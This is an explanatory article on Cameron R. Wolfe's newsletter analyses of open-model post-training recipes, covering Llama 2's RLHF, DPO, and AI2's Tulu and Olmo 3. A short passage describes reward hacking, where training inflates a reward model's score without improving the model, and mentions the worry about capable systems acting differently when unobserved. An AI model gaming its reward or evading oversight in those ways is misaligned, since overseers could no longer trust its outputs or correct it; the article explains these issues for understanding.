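# Cameron R. Wolfe's analyses of open-model alignment recipes, from Llama 2 to Tulu and Olmo 3

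## Wolfe's newsletter and the parts of a post-training recipe

Cameron R. Wolfe is a machine learning researcher who writes *Deep (Learning) Focus*, a newsletter that explains published AI research from first principles. Many of its posts cover how developers turn a large language model (LLM), which at first can do little more than continue a piece of text, into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. A post-training recipe is the published sequence of data and training steps that does this. Wolfe has analyzed the recipe for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and later those for Tulu and Olmo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (AI2).

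Wolfe did a doctorate in computer science at Rice University from 2020 to 2023, according to a personal page headed *Leveraging AI to solve practical problems at scale…*, and worked as a research scientist at Alegion for most of that time. Wolfe's stated aim on the page is to be "a bridge between academia and industry". Wolfe was Director of AI at Rebuy from 2023 to 2024, the position listed in the byline of *LLaMA-2 from the Ground Up*. By July 2025, the byline of *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* listed Wolfe as a Senior Research Scientist at Netflix. None of these employers built the models in question, so Wolfe analyzes the recipes as an outsider, using the same papers available to everyone else. The newsletter has over 51,000 subscribers by Wolfe's count, a large readership for such technical material.

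Wolfe's explainers introduce the concepts a reader needs, walk through the paper with quotations from it between paragraphs, and close with takeaways. The Llama 2 piece starts with normalization layers and attention heads, reaches fine-tuning about a third of the way in, and ends with lessons under headings like "RLHF is powerful". Wolfe runs no new experiments for these pieces, so every number comes from someone else's paper. Wolfe selects and explains the results and occasionally adds a hypothesis. These explanations and hypotheses often appear in the same paragraph as the paper's findings, which makes it easy to credit the paper with a claim that is Wolfe's.

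Wolfe also revisits old posts, and *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* now opens with a November 2025 note that sends readers to a modernized version. The *Deep (Learning) Focus* archive dates the Olmo 3 piece to 15 December 2025 and lists five posts from the first three months of 2026, on reinforcement learning methods and evaluation. A sixth, on scaling laws for reinforcement learning, probably followed around April, based on the newsletter's listing in the directory Reletter. All six cover a method or a measurement problem, so Olmo 3 is the last recipe among these posts that Wolfe analyzed from start to finish.

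### Two meanings of alignment

In *The Story of RLHF*, Wolfe defines alignment as "teaching an LLM to produce output that aligns with human desires". The definition is vague until a developer picks criteria, and Wolfe lists some common ones. Helpfulness means that the model does what the user asks and follows detailed instructions, safety that it avoids "unsafe" responses, and factuality that it does not make things up. Meta used helpfulness and safety for Llama 2, while OpenAI used helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness for InstructGPT, the 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT.

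Wolfe puts "unsafe" in quotation marks and doesn't define it. In practice, the people who write the annotators' instructions decide what the word covers. Wolfe adds in a footnote to the Llama 2 piece that many researchers and practitioners had "heavily criticized" popular models for refusing to answer, and that some people thought alignment made the underlying model worse for this reason.

Researchers who worry about dangerous AI use "alignment" for a different problem: how to make sure that a system at least as capable as its overseers pursues the goals they intend and stays under their control. A developer can check alignment in Wolfe's sense by reading a few thousand responses. A model that passes this check could still fail in the other sense, which depends on what it would do in situations nobody has tried, or when it has reason to think nobody is watching.

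Wolfe comes closest to taking a position on that second problem in *The Story of RLHF*, which quotes a 2020 OpenAI paper on summarization by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues. They wrote that "longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems" partly motivated their work, and they expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to become subtler and more safety-critical. Wolfe credits them with "an incredible amount of foresight" but gives no opinion on whether their method would keep a much more capable system in check. The explainers on particular recipes use "alignment" only in the engineering sense.

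Wolfe often uses "misalignment" in a more modest sense, to mean a gap between what a training step optimizes and what the developer wants from it. Recipes have several stages because of these gaps. Each stage corrects a shortcoming of the previous one, usually by introducing a new proxy for what people want, which has shortcomings of its own.

### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The model gains most of its knowledge at this stage but is still poor at conversation, and Wolfe describes its output as repetitive and uninteresting.

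Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but it is applied only to the responses in a much smaller set of prompts and answers. SFT quickly teaches format and basic instruction following. But people have to write the examples, and the quality of their writing varies. The model learns from the weak examples as well as the strong ones, and the objective doesn't reward it for doing better than they do. Wolfe is most concerned about the misalignment between training, which raises the probability of human-written text, and the developer's goal of producing text that people judge to be good.

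Collecting preference data doesn't require annotators to write responses. The model generates two or more responses to a prompt, and an annotator says which is better. Comparing is easier than composing, and people can often recognize a better answer than they could write. Ranking several responses at once also yields a lot of data for the effort. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had about 40 annotators rank four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

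Annotators cannot sit beside the training run and grade every response, so the developer trains a reward model to stand in for them. This is usually a copy of the language model with its final layer, the one that predicts tokens, swapped for a layer that outputs a single number. It takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a score *r(x, y)*. The standard training loss for one pair of responses is

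$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression inside the logarithm comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one item to the other. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a 2 and the rejected one a 1. The difference is 1, the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are the wrong way round, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. Only the difference counts. Adding ten points to every response would leave the loss unchanged, and a score means nothing except in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

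Wolfe presents Bradley-Terry as the most popular choice and names an alternative, but says little about what it assumes. Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF and worked on Tulu, examines those assumptions in his slides for *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book. He lists the conditions under which a single number can represent a person's preferences and concludes that essentially none of them hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during labeling and depend on framing. When responses are complex, preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. They also have several dimensions, which the reward model reduces to one. The method works well enough to be standard, but a high reward score is weaker evidence of quality than it would be if those conditions held.

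With a reward model in hand, the developer can begin the reinforcement learning in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model, which the literature calls the policy at this point, generates a response to a prompt. The reward model scores the finished response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Then the cycle repeats with new responses. The quantity that training tries to maximize is

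$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy π. The second is the KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the reference model that training started from, normally the SFT model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To estimate it, the developer samples responses from the current policy and takes the average of

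$$\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

A response that has become ten times more likely than it was under the reference model contributes about 2.3 to this average. With β at 0.1, this subtracts 0.23 points from the reward, so a shift that large is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by at least that much. The higher β is, the closer the model stays to the SFT model and the less it can change to raise its score.

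The KL penalty holds the policy back because the reward model is an imperfect proxy for human preferences, and reinforcement learning is good at finding its flaws. In the Llama 2 piece, Wolfe describes this problem, called reward hacking, as training that inflates the preference score without improving the model. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. A system that satisfies a flawed measure of what people want is a central case both in the everyday engineering Wolfe covers and in the larger worry about AI.

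The usual algorithm in early RLHF was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far any single update can move the policy. The KL penalty separately discourages the policy from moving too far in total from a fixed starting point. PPO uses a lot of memory because, by Wolfe's count, a developer must keep four models loaded: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts how much reward a partial response will eventually earn.

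Wolfe's early and later posts use opposite terms for the same RLHF procedure, which can confuse readers. *The Story of RLHF*, which cites papers from October 2023, calls the procedure "offline" because the human comparisons arrive in large batches between rounds of training. His 2025 post on DPO calls the reinforcement learning step "online" because the policy generates the responses it learns from as it trains. The later usage is now standard, and comparisons between PPO and its alternatives depend on it.

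Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the same pipeline but divides it slightly differently. Lambert counts training an instruction-following model as the first of three steps, while Wolfe treats SFT as the starting point and counts from the collection of preferences. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Wolfe's 2025 posts quote the book, though *The Story of RLHF* is older than the book.

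Wolfe's evidence that RLHF beats imitation comes from two OpenAI papers. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with RLHF to those of a model ten times larger with SFT alone. In the InstructGPT paper, annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger, and preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Wolfe explains these results by arguing that comparisons are cleaner data than demonstrations, that the model can learn from responses no annotator could have written, and that reward models track human judgment better than older automatic metrics did. These explanations are sensible, but the preference results only compare finished models. They do not measure how much of the gain came from each cause, or how much came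 simply from the extra human labeling.

Two later methods change the last part of the sequence. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model's score with a program that checks whether the answer is right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) gives the example of running a unit test on code the model has written.

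### Open recipes and closed laboratories

Most of the assistants people use come from companies that publish little about how they align them. In the Llama 2 piece, Wolfe calls the process at most closed laboratories "highly proprietary" and quotes Meta's researchers as saying that this secrecy was holding back alignment research in the wider community. By the end of 2025, Wolfe thought the situation had worsened. In *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, Wolfe writes that openness had declined as the top laboratories concentrated on proprietary models, and that most of the models companies described as open were only open-weight, meaning that their developers had released the parameters and perhaps a technical report. A fully open model also comes with its data, code and recipe. Wolfe estimates that before Olmo 3 an outside group might have had to spend millions of dollars on experiments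 just to find a working recipe.

One dispute shows why the extra disclosure is useful. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that RLVR could improve a model's mathematics even when the rewards were random, which should teach it nothing. One suspected cause was contamination. If the test questions had been in the pretraining data of Qwen 2.5, the Chinese open-weight model in which the effect appeared, almost any further training might have drawn out answers it had already memorized. Outsiders could not check because Qwen's developers had not released that data. AI2's team, which had access to Olmo 3's training data, removed its overlap with the test questions, trained with random rewards, and saw no improvement.

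Wolfe does not accept this apparent evidence of contamination as conclusive. Qwen 2.5 often writes code to reason through math problems, which helps it solve them. PPO and related algorithms cap the size of each update in a way that holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so even random rewards can strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. AI2's team had used a version with a looser cap, which weakens this effect, so it had changed both the data and the algorithm. Wolfe judges it unclear which change made the gain disappear. Shao and colleagues themselves proposed the explanation based on the cap, and anyone with enough computing power could test it on Olmo 3 by restoring the old cap.

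It is harder to say how far such findings apply to GPT, Gemini or Claude. In *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026), Wolfe wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning models almost always uses GRPO, a lighter relative of PPO without a value model. He added in a footnote that this is true of open research, and that the closed laboratories are probably using something else.

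## Wolfe's 2023 reading of the Llama 2 recipe

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, most open models had stopped at SFT. In *The History of Open-Source LLMs*, Wolfe attributes this to the cost of RLHF, which took a lot of computing power and paid annotation, and to closed laboratories keeping their data to themselves. Many developers turned instead to imitation, a cheap method in which they trained an open model to copy answers collected from a stronger proprietary one. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations for about $300 and claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

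The enthusiasm faded after Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that imitation models picked up ChatGPT's style without much of its knowledge. Annotators rated them highly anyway, because factual errors are hard to spot in a fluent answer. LIMA, also from 2023, did surprisingly well with SFT on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Its researchers proposed that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which format to answer in.

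Llama 2 was one of the first open-weight models whose developers invested heavily in both SFT and RLHF. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's training process, and Wolfe explains the paper in *LLaMA-2 from the Ground Up*. Wolfe's outline of the recipe is right, though a few details differ from the paper.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Meta started SFT with public instruction data, which was too uneven and too narrow for dialogue. Results improved when it replaced millions of third-party examples with a much smaller set from its own annotation vendors. It stopped collecting at 27,540 examples. Wolfe describes the curated set as a mixture of vendor data and filtered public data, but Touvron and colleagues mention only the vendors.

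Wolfe also writes that further SFT data brought diminishing returns. Meta published no curve showing this, but its researchers compared 180 handwritten answers with the SFT model's own and found the model's were often just as good. They concluded that annotators' time would be better spent comparing answers.

Wolfe says, without citing a source, that Llama 2-Chat, the assistant version, was trained on roughly 100,000 dialogue examples during SFT. Two passes over the curated set of 27,540 examples would come to only about 55,000. The public data from the first phase could make up the difference, but the paper doesn't give its size. The figure could also come from a Meta product page listed in Wolfe's bibliography, though it isn't in Meta's (2023) launch announcement. Without a source for the 100,000 figure, 27,540 is the safer number to quote.

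Wolfe's other figure, over a million human preferences, is correct. Touvron and colleagues count 1,418,091 comparisons, and the catalogue entry on Microsoft's *Llama 2 7b chat* page gives "over one million new human-annotated examples".

For each of these comparisons, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model and chose one. The annotator then graded the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Each comparison concerned either helpfulness or safety, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each of the two. Meta used the two-response format mainly to collect as many different prompts as possible. In *The Story of RLHF*, Wolfe explains the format as a way to make the work easier and the judgments more accurate, which may well also be true.

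A reward model is reliable only on the kind of text it was trained on, and each new version of Llama 2-Chat produced slightly different text. Meta therefore collected new comparisons of the latest model's responses every week and kept retraining. Wolfe says there were five RLHF versions, one for each batch of preference data. But there were 14 batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, so some versions must have drawn on several new batches.

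### The margin loss

Meta used the four grades to adjust the reward model's loss. It subtracted a margin *m* from the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}}) - m\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one. With no margin, the loss is 0.31. Meta tested two sets of margins, and the larger set subtracts 3 from the gap when the annotator called the chosen response significantly better. The gap of 1 then becomes −2, and the loss rises to 2.13. Although the reward model has ranked the pair correctly, training still pushes the scores strongly apart, and the loss doesn't return to 0.31 until the gap reaches 4 points.

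Wolfe explains the purpose of the margin but doesn't report how much it helped. Touvron and colleagues tested it on the helpfulness reward model, measuring how often the model gave the higher score to the response the annotator preferred.

| Annotator's grade | Margin | Loss at a gap of 1 | Accuracy without margins | Accuracy with margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 2.13 | 79.1% | 80.7% |
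| Better | 2 | 1.31 | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.69 | 59.8% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 0 | 0.31 | 54.5% | 54.3% |

The margin was a minor refinement that raised overall accuracy from 62.5% to 62.9%. It also pushed scores toward the extremes, which Meta's researchers noted could be a problem for PPO.

### Rejection sampling, then PPO

Meta used only rejection sampling fine-tuning for the first four RLHF versions. Suppose the model writes four explanations of the tides for a child, and the reward model scores them −0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.9. Meta would discard the first three and fine-tune on the fourth as if an annotator had written it. The model would then learn from an answer that scored 1.4 points above the median of 0.5. With more samples, the best score tends to rise while the median stays about the same, so drawing dozens can help. But if the reward model scored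 the fourth answer highly only because it sounded confident, the model learns to sound confident.

PPO draws one response per prompt and updates the model between batches, so later responses come from a changed model, whereas rejection sampling collects a whole dataset from a frozen model and then trains on it. Meta added PPO only for the fifth version, starting from the rejection-sampled model. PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations at about 330 seconds each for the 70-billion-parameter (70B) model, or roughly 18 to 37 hours. The KL penalty was light (β = 0.005), so a response that had become ten times more likely lost only about 0.01 points of a rescaled reward.

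In early rounds, the model trained only on samples from the round before, and it began to lose skills. The third version was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier rounds. Wolfe presents this as a guard against regressions, which is how Meta used it, but the evidence is informal. Touvron and colleagues noticed the rhyming problem by reading outputs, and they give no figures to support their claim that the fix helped considerably.

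Only the 70B model generated samples for this stage. The smaller models were trained on its best answers, which Wolfe notes in a footnote is a form of knowledge distillation, or training a small model on a large one's output. It resembles the imitation training that had disappointed people a few months earlier, although here a reward model selected the answers and the teacher came from the same family. Meta left studying the effect of this step for future work, so the smaller chat models provide little evidence of what RLHF would have done for them without the 70B model's answers.

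### Ghost Attention

Early RLHF versions of Llama 2 stopped following standing instructions, such as a request to act as Napoleon, after a few turns. Meta's fix, Ghost Attention, changes the training data rather than the model's attention mechanism.

Meta took existing dialogues and attached an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" to every user message. The latest RLHF model then generated replies, which followed the instruction because it was repeated in every message. Next, Meta deleted the instruction from every message except the first and fine-tuned on the result, so the model learned to keep following an instruction it had been given only once. Wolfe covers these steps but doesn't mention that Meta set the loss to zero on all the earlier turns, so the model learned only from the last reply. The earlier replies might not have followed the instruction, and training on them could have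 done harm.

In a human evaluation, the model without Ghost Attention recalled its assigned attributes 100% of the time at turn 2, 10% at turn 4 and 0% at turn 6. With Ghost Attention, recall was 100% at every turn tested, up to turn 20. The test covered only public figures and hobbies, both of which were in the training data. Touvron and colleagues also show the model sticking to kinds of instructions it hadn't been trained on, such as answering only in haiku, but only in individual examples.

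### How the recipe differs from InstructGPT's

Wolfe treats Llama 2's RLHF as InstructGPT's with a few modifications. The table combines Wolfe's account of InstructGPT with the figures in Meta's paper.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Llama 2-Chat (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | About 13,000 | 27,540 curated, after a first phase on public data |
| Annotator's task | Rank four to nine responses | Choose between two and grade the difference |
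| Preference data | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 1,418,091 pairs |
| Reward models | One | Two |
| Optimization | PPO | Rejection sampling, with PPO added for the last version |
| Protection against lost skills | Pretraining updates mixed into PPO | Best samples kept from earlier rounds |

OpenAI's and Meta's preference datasets are closer in size than they look. OpenAI's 33,000 prompts would have yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, at six to 36 pairs per ranking. But pairs from one ranking share a prompt, and Meta wanted varied prompts.

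### Wolfe's case for RLHF over SFT

Meta's researchers had doubts about reinforcement learning at first. Many of them preferred supervised annotation, and they recall that reinforcement learning seemed "somewhat shadowy" to people who worked on language. By the end, they called it highly effective. Wolfe takes its effectiveness as a main lesson of the paper and argues for it at more length in *The Story of RLHF*.

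Annotators find it easier to compare answers than to write them. Wolfe adds that the easier task lets each comparison focus on a single criterion and makes labels faster to collect. The extra labels help because reinforcement learning usually needs more data than SFT.

Wolfe next says that RLHF can reward answers better than any the annotators could have written. Touvron and colleagues compare this to art, which people can judge without being able to make it. They go further than Wolfe and attribute the superior writing abilities of language models fundamentally to RLHF. In *Llama 2*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert wrote that the Llama 2 paper was the first to say RLHF raises a model's ceiling, when other groups had played it down as a tool for style or safety.

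All of this depends on the reward model. Wolfe calls reward models "surprisingly accurate" and compares them with older metrics such as ROUGE. ROUGE counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, so it is an easy metric to beat.

Wolfe acknowledges that RLHF has problems. It needs a lot of preference data, which is expensive. Training can be unstable and is more complicated than SFT, and it can perform poorly when criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. On Interconnects, Lambert estimated that the 1.4 million preference comparisons Meta bought cost about $25 million at market rates, a rough estimate that he had to correct by a factor of two soon after posting.

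### How well the evidence supports it

Comparing two answers is probably easier than writing one, but it gets harder as the model improves. Touvron and colleagues report that the share of pairs graded "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the 14 batches, because annotators were more often choosing between two good answers.

A bigger problem with the claim about the ceiling is that people can mistake polish for quality. In Wolfe's own history of open models, annotators preferred imitation models that wrote like ChatGPT but got more facts wrong. In a milder case from Meta's evaluation, Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT both answered some factual questions correctly, and annotators preferred Llama 2-Chat for its style. Training on such judgments will improve whatever annotators respond to, which includes accuracy only as far as they can check it.

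Reward models loosely track human judgment. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of its test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 58.6% for GPT-4 prompted to pick the better answer. Meta's model reached 80.7% on pairs where one response was significantly better, but did little better than chance on near-ties, which matter less and which people also disagree about. Its average scores also rose in line with human quality ratings. Still, "surprisingly accurate" is a generous description of a model that disagreed with annotators on more than a third of the test pairs.

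Meta had people rate the finished model's helpfulness on about 4,000 prompts, with three raters each. Wolfe reports that they found Llama 2-Chat more helpful than a range of open and proprietary models. The 34B version won more than 75% of comparisons with Vicuna and Falcon models of similar size. The 70B version won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Meta called that result "competitive", which is a better description than Wolfe's. Raters agreed least in close contests like this one, and the prompts included no coding or reasoning. Removing the system prompt that Meta had given ChatGPT raised Llama 2-Chat's win rate to 44%, a bigger change than the original gap between the two models.

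Wolfe warns that human evaluation is subjective and noisy. Lambert was impressed on release day, but soon afterwards he wrote in *Llama 2 follow-up*, on Interconnects, that the RLHF-trained models hadn't passed many people's "sniff test".

The human evaluation compares Llama 2-Chat with other companies' models, which had different pretraining, so it can't show whether RLHF beats SFT. For the effect of RLHF itself, Wolfe relies on a chart of Llama 2-Chat's win rate against ChatGPT after each stage of training. The win rate rises with every round, and Wolfe concludes that "SFT alone only gets us so far". But one of the chart's judges is Meta's own reward model. Training had selected for high scores from reward models like it, so a rise in its scores was to be expected whether or not the answers got better.

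Meta's researchers saw the danger and checked the results against a second reward model, trained on a broader set of public data. They found no divergence. GPT-4, which they also used as a judge, preferred the final model to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time, a smaller lead than Meta's reward model showed. Human raters, who judged answers to different prompts, preferred it about 53% of the time, excluding ties. So the improvement over the SFT model is probably real but smaller than the chart suggests.

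Even if the improvement was real, it could have come from the extra data. The SFT model learned from 27,540 curated examples and some public data, while the RLHF models had all that plus 1.4 million human judgments. Touvron and colleagues report no experiment that spent the same annotation budget on more written answers. Their check of 180 examples suggests that more written answers wouldn't have helped much, which is a reason to expect RLHF to win that comparison.

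It's also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed. Four of the five versions used rejection sampling, which is SFT on answers picked by a reward model. Wolfe counts it as reinforcement learning, as Meta does. Meta added PPO, the algorithm most people meant when they argued about RLHF, only at the end, and Lambert saw just "a small nudge" from it in the same chart. Llama 2 is better evidence that human comparisons and a decent reward model help than that PPO does.

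Outside researchers couldn't fill in the missing comparisons. Wolfe praises the paper for making alignment research much more transparent, and it did describe the process in unusual detail. Meta also released the model weights and some starting code, but Lambert found no sign of the reward models or the preference data. He was particularly annoyed about the reward models. He wrote on Interconnects that RLHF exploits whatever is in the reward model, "for better or worse", and nobody had published a strong one for others to examine.

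## Tulu, Olmo 3 and the changed recipe of 2025

Open developers soon had less need of the reward models that Meta had not released. In May 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published DPO, which trains a model directly on preference pairs. Lambert recalls in *Tülu 3*, an Interconnects post, that no model with a clear impact used DPO until that autumn, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. Zephyr-Beta and AI2's Tulu 2 were among the models that then showed it could work.

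Wolfe seems not to have written a separate explainer on Tulu. He cites Tulu 3 in his post on DPO and in his post on Olmo 3, where it appears mainly as a source of prompts and methods that AI2 reused. The 2025 recipe he analyzes in detail is therefore Olmo 3's.

### From Tulu 2 to Olmo 3

AI2 built Tulu 2 from the same pretrained Llama 2 models that Meta used, but with far less post-training. After SFT, it ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models, scored by GPT-4. This replaced Meta's 1.4 million human comparisons, two reward models and five rounds of RLHF.

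A year later, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) applied a longer recipe to Llama 3.1, at sizes up to 405 billion parameters. It kept SFT and DPO and added a third stage, RLVR, for tasks such as math where a program can check the answer. AI2 (2025) reported in its newsletter that the 405B version performed on par with GPT-4o and beat earlier open-weight models of its size, including Meta's own version of Llama 3.1. RLVR also raised scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, more at 405B than at 8B or 70B.

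AI2 published the data and code for all three stages. According to its page on Tulu 3, it also published them for the other algorithms it had considered. But nobody outside Meta could inspect what Llama 3.1 had learned in pretraining. With Olmo 3, AI2 applied a similar sequence of stages to a model it had pretrained itself.

| | Tulu 2 (2023) | Tulu 3 (2024) | Olmo 3 Think (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
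| Starting model | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3 Base |
| Stages | SFT, DPO | SFT, DPO, RLVR | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Basis for preferring a response | GPT-4's scores | GPT-4o's scores | Size of the model that wrote it |
| Pretraining data published | No | No | Yes |

### DPO and its implicit reward model

The goal of RLHF, a high expected reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact mathematical solution. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* gives it as

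$$\pi^{*}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. *Z(x)* rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Computing *Z(x)* would mean summing over every possible response to the prompt, so a developer can't calculate the best policy directly from a reward model.

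DPO avoids the problem by solving the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Wolfe calls this an implicit reward, because it comes from the probabilities of two language models and needs no separate scorer. The standard reward-model loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. *Z(x)* is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Putting the model in training in place of the ideal policy gives the DPO loss:

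$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, a common choice, and training makes the chosen response 148 times more likely than under the reference model and the rejected one 148 times less likely. The logarithms are then 5 and −5, the gap in implicit reward is 1, and the loss is 0.31, the same as an ordinary reward model would get for a gap of 1. Spread over a 200-token response, a factor of 148 is a change of about 2.5% per token.

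Wolfe argues that DPO still involves reward modeling, though many practitioners think it doesn't. Its objective is a reward model's objective, and the policy itself serves as the reward model. DPO still requires fewer resources than PPO, because it keeps two copies of the model in memory instead of four and generates no text during training.

The loss also gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly. A pair misranked by 1 point gets an update weight of 0.73, while one ranked correctly by 1 point gets 0.27. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, their model's output degenerated.

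Wolfe then proves that a model that matches the ideal policy's preferences is "guaranteed to be optimal". The proof is sound, but the condition is hard to meet because a real dataset contains only a few of the responses a model could give. The loss also depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. It can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has compared.

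### The gap between online and offline training

PPO and DPO aim at the same objective, and for a while many researchers treated them as interchangeable, or "positioned as equivalent", as Song, Swamy and colleagues put it in *The Importance of Online Data*. They argue that offline methods need a dataset covering the full range of responses the model might produce, while online methods can work with narrower coverage because the model keeps generating new responses that are then scored.

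Experiments supported the same conclusion. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a clear advantage for online methods in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Hamish Ivison and colleagues at AI2 found that PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in math and 1.2% in general domains. Better preference data made a bigger difference, with gains of up to 8% in instruction following and truthfulness. The gap between PPO and DPO was small, and DPO is more stable and takes less compute, which is probably why Tulu 3 still used it later that year.

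Wolfe's emphasis changed over the second half of 2025. The July post on DPO described its results as comparable in quality to RLHF's and mentioned only near the end that "a performance gap can exist", citing the DeepMind and AI2 studies. In September, Wolfe devoted a whole post to the gap, *Online versus Offline RL for LLMs*. Three weeks later, in *REINFORCE*, Wolfe argued that the many people who avoid online reinforcement learning because PPO needs a lot of computing resources and is hard to tune should switch to a simpler online algorithm. The REINFORCE algorithm, which dates from 1992, needs no value model, and Wolfe thinks it can perform about as well as PPO on language models.

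In an undated overview of reinforcement learning, probably from mid-2026, Wolfe writes that studies "consistently show" a benefit from training on the model's own current output. The benefit is greatest on hard tasks. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a fixed dataset of its responses may not contain a good one, whereas online training can find a success and learn from it.

Wolfe adds that developers can get much of the benefit of online training by periodically refreshing an offline dataset. Meta did something similar for Llama 2 by collecting new comparisons in weekly batches, so the first recipe Wolfe analyzed was closer to online training than the DPO recipes that followed it.

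*Humanline*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, accepts that online samples have an advantage but attributes it to how people perceive probabilities rather than to online training itself. It proposes selecting training data from any source in a way that mimics this perception, and builds the selection into variants of DPO and other objectives. If this works widely, developers could avoid much of the expense of generating responses during training.

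### Imitation, then contrast

Olmo 3 comes in several versions. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and Olmo 3 RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO for researchers who study reinforcement learning. Wolfe spends the most time on Think.

Olmo 3's first post-training stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate about 2.3 million examples, more than 80 times as many as Meta curated for Llama 2. Where a prompt lacked a complete response, AI2 used one of two Chinese reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B, to write the reasoning and the answer. It then filtered the results, for instance by running code against generated test cases.

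AI2's version differs from the disappointing ChatGPT imitations of 2023 in two ways that probably matter. The student model trains on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers, and software filters out many of the wrong answers. AI2 also used far more data than LIMA, which succeeded with 1,000 examples. That many may still be enough for ordinary conversation, but AI2 was teaching long chains of reasoning.

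Even so, imitation had a limit. The SFT model got worse when AI2 trained it further on responses from Qwen-3-32B, another strong open-weight model. The SFT model improved when AI2 instead ran DPO on preference pairs, with Qwen-3-32B's responses as the chosen half and responses from Qwen-3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, as the rejected half. The final datasets had 150,000 pairs for the 7B model and 200,000 for the 32B.

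AI2 took the idea from work on delta learning by Scott Geng and colleagues, which proposes that the quality of a preference pair depends mainly on the difference between its two responses, and much less on how good either one is. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, illustrate this with a version of Tulu 3 8B that scored 76.0% on a test of grade-school math. SFT on responses from weaker models lowered its score to 46.4%, while DPO on pairs of weak responses raised it to 81.5%.

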